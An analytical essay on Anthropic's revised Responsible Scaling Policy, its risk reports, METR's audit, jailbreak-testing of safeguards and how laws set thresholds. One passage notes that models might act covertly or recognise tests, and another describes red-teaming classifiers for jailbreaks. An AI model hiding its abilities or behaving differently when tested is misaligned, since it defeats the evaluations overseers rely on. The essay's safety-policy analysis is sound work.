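Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections in any case, but the more demanding measures, including security against theft by states, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep the risk acceptably low. Instead, it publishes goals for improving its safeguards, which it doesn't regard as firm commitments, and regular risk reports that explain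 its decisions.

The policy also relies less on specified tests. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company says it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed. It recommends that developers provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

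Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, assess the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though the views are their own. They report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could bring large costs or a pause. They were negative at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive mainly because they thought the risk reports and published goals would make the company more open. Losing the pause worried them less than it worried others, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not adopt similar protections. On balance, they prefer honesty about these limits to promises that a company won't keep.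 But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open.

Critics were less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them would make future cooperation harder. A second post by Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had made a similar complaint in May 2025, pointing out that the company originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but then released Opus 4 without a full definition. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced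 the promise, and that its policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

The critics are right that this is an important change. Doubt used to count against going ahead, but Anthropic can now describe its doubt in a risk report and continue. It has kept one stricter promise, which is to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. That promise depends on uncertain measurements of both its own model and its competitors' models.

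Later events give some support to the argument about incentives. In November 2026, Anthropic judged its newest model to be below the threshold for automated research, then declared a day later that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company expects its research to go. The policy's threshold covers a doubling of progress that the company either observes or expects, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for a measurement that would have come too late. It might have been slower to declare this if a pause had depended on it, although an awkward finding that METR published five days before the declaration may also have influenced the decision.

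### Safeguards have to be measured too

If a developer assumes that its model is dangerous, it can base its safety case on the protections around the model. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), similarly writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers adopt and how they test them.

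The strongest objection is in the last part of that sentence. When a model is certainly dangerous, p is 1 and the expected loss after safeguards is (1 − r) × L. With L = 1,000, safeguards that prevent half the harm leave an expected loss of 500, and safeguards that prevent 99% leave 10. The developer no longer needs to know p, but for a given L, the expected loss now depends only on r.

Estimating r is much like ruling out a capability. If testers fail to get past the safeguards, either the safeguards are strong or the testers weren't good enough. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an attempt to improve the testers. The company had been paying outsiders who found jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to give forbidden help. It aimed to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all the hundreds of participants combined. It compared an automated system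 with the rewards programmes it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

This comparison ranks two methods of attack. It shows that the automated system is at least as good as the outsiders, but not how many jailbreaks both missed. The overlap between their findings could give a rough estimate. Suppose the automated system finds 40 jailbreaks and the outsiders find 30, of which 20 are the same. The system has found two thirds of what the outsiders found, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 40 are two thirds of a total of 60. Together they have found 50, which leaves about ten. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. But the estimate assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. If some are hard for both groups to find, the true number left is higher, and those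 may be the ones that matter most.

Even so, safeguards are in one respect easier to test than dangerous capabilities. A tester can safely attempt the real task of getting past the classifier, but nobody can safely attempt to make the weapon. A developer can also repair a safeguard once someone breaks it. But the estimate of r goes out of date as attackers adapt, perhaps with help from more capable models.

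Safeguards are harder to test when the danger comes from the model itself. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that this risk is low through a chain of eight claims, much like a safety case. One claim is that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misaligned behaviour. But the first claim rules out a capability, stating that its models probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly. The company acknowledges that these abilities might be stronger than it believes, that they might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. A case based on safeguards can therefore still depend on evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, even though it was supposed to replace that evidence.

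### What an auditor can add

Outside auditors can check whether a developer has drawn reasonable conclusions from uncertain evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, which serves as an early warning. Both can be true because a warning can be due well before a catastrophe becomes likely. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had no independent reason to suspect that the models had already crossed the threshold.

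Anthropic's policy sets sensible conditions for such reviewers. They must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on developers like Anthropic. They receive the risk report with only legally required omissions, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, has been able to request a review.

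Otherwise, a full review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the report omits too much. A company that underestimates its models could therefore avoid the review that would have exposed the mistake.

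More access doesn't remove ambiguity from the evidence, which I'd rate as a more basic limit than secrecy.

 

METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating and noted that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. An auditor can tell the public that a number is uncertain, or that a company has chosen the convenient end of a range, but can't narrow the range without better data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the omissions from that assessment, also said that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture, ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic has promised to let evaluators work inside the company, which would at least let them ask for new measurements.

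### Rules that need no capability score

A developer could avoid the question of thresholds by treating every frontier model as if it had crossed them. Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections comes close to this for known biological weapons. Nobody has to show that a model is dangerous before Anthropic turns on the classifiers, so a saturated test can't delay them.

The main objection is cost. The approach suits inexpensive safeguards but is hard to defend for those that cost 100 times as much, since most of the models they restrict may be harmless. At the highest thresholds, the recommended security may not exist. Someone also has to decide which models are at the frontier. This requires only a ranking, but a ranking based on general ability can miss a small model that is unusually good at designing viruses.

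Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment work. Neither step required proof that a particular model was dangerous.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay to the training run or compliance with the 14-day rule, because nobody outside the company saw the run's original date and Anthropic decides for itself which research is exempt as safety work. It still believes that the company moved the date, because the company's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Even a rule that doesn't depend on a capability score can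 therefore need someone to verify that the developer has followed it.

### What the law depends on

Current laws mostly rely on computing power to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. These figures can't saturate, and a regulator can check them without running any tests. But computing power is an input to training, so a more efficient method can produce the same ability below the threshold.

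The second is in what developers must then do, which depends heavily on their own evaluations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess their thresholds, but it doesn't set a score that a model must stay below. Williams and Freund note that it also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that the European code of practice calls for safety and security reports broadly similar in content to Anthropic's risk reports. A developer could accurately describe a saturated test in all of these documents and still comply, even though the test no longer supports any conclusion. The code also requires a tier of risk that the model has not reached, which is stricter because the developer needs an evaluation that can still show the model is below that tier.

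Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A regulator with that power could reject an argument that relied on a saturated test. It would still have to decide how much doubt to accept, and would need staff who understood the evidence as well as the developers did.

Amodei's November essay proposes principles for legislation, and according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Like Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the wait would apply even if no dangerous capability had been found. It would give evaluators ample time for METR's time-horizon tests, which take a week or two, and perhaps for a small trial of written plans. It would be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took almost eight months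 from its first session to publication.
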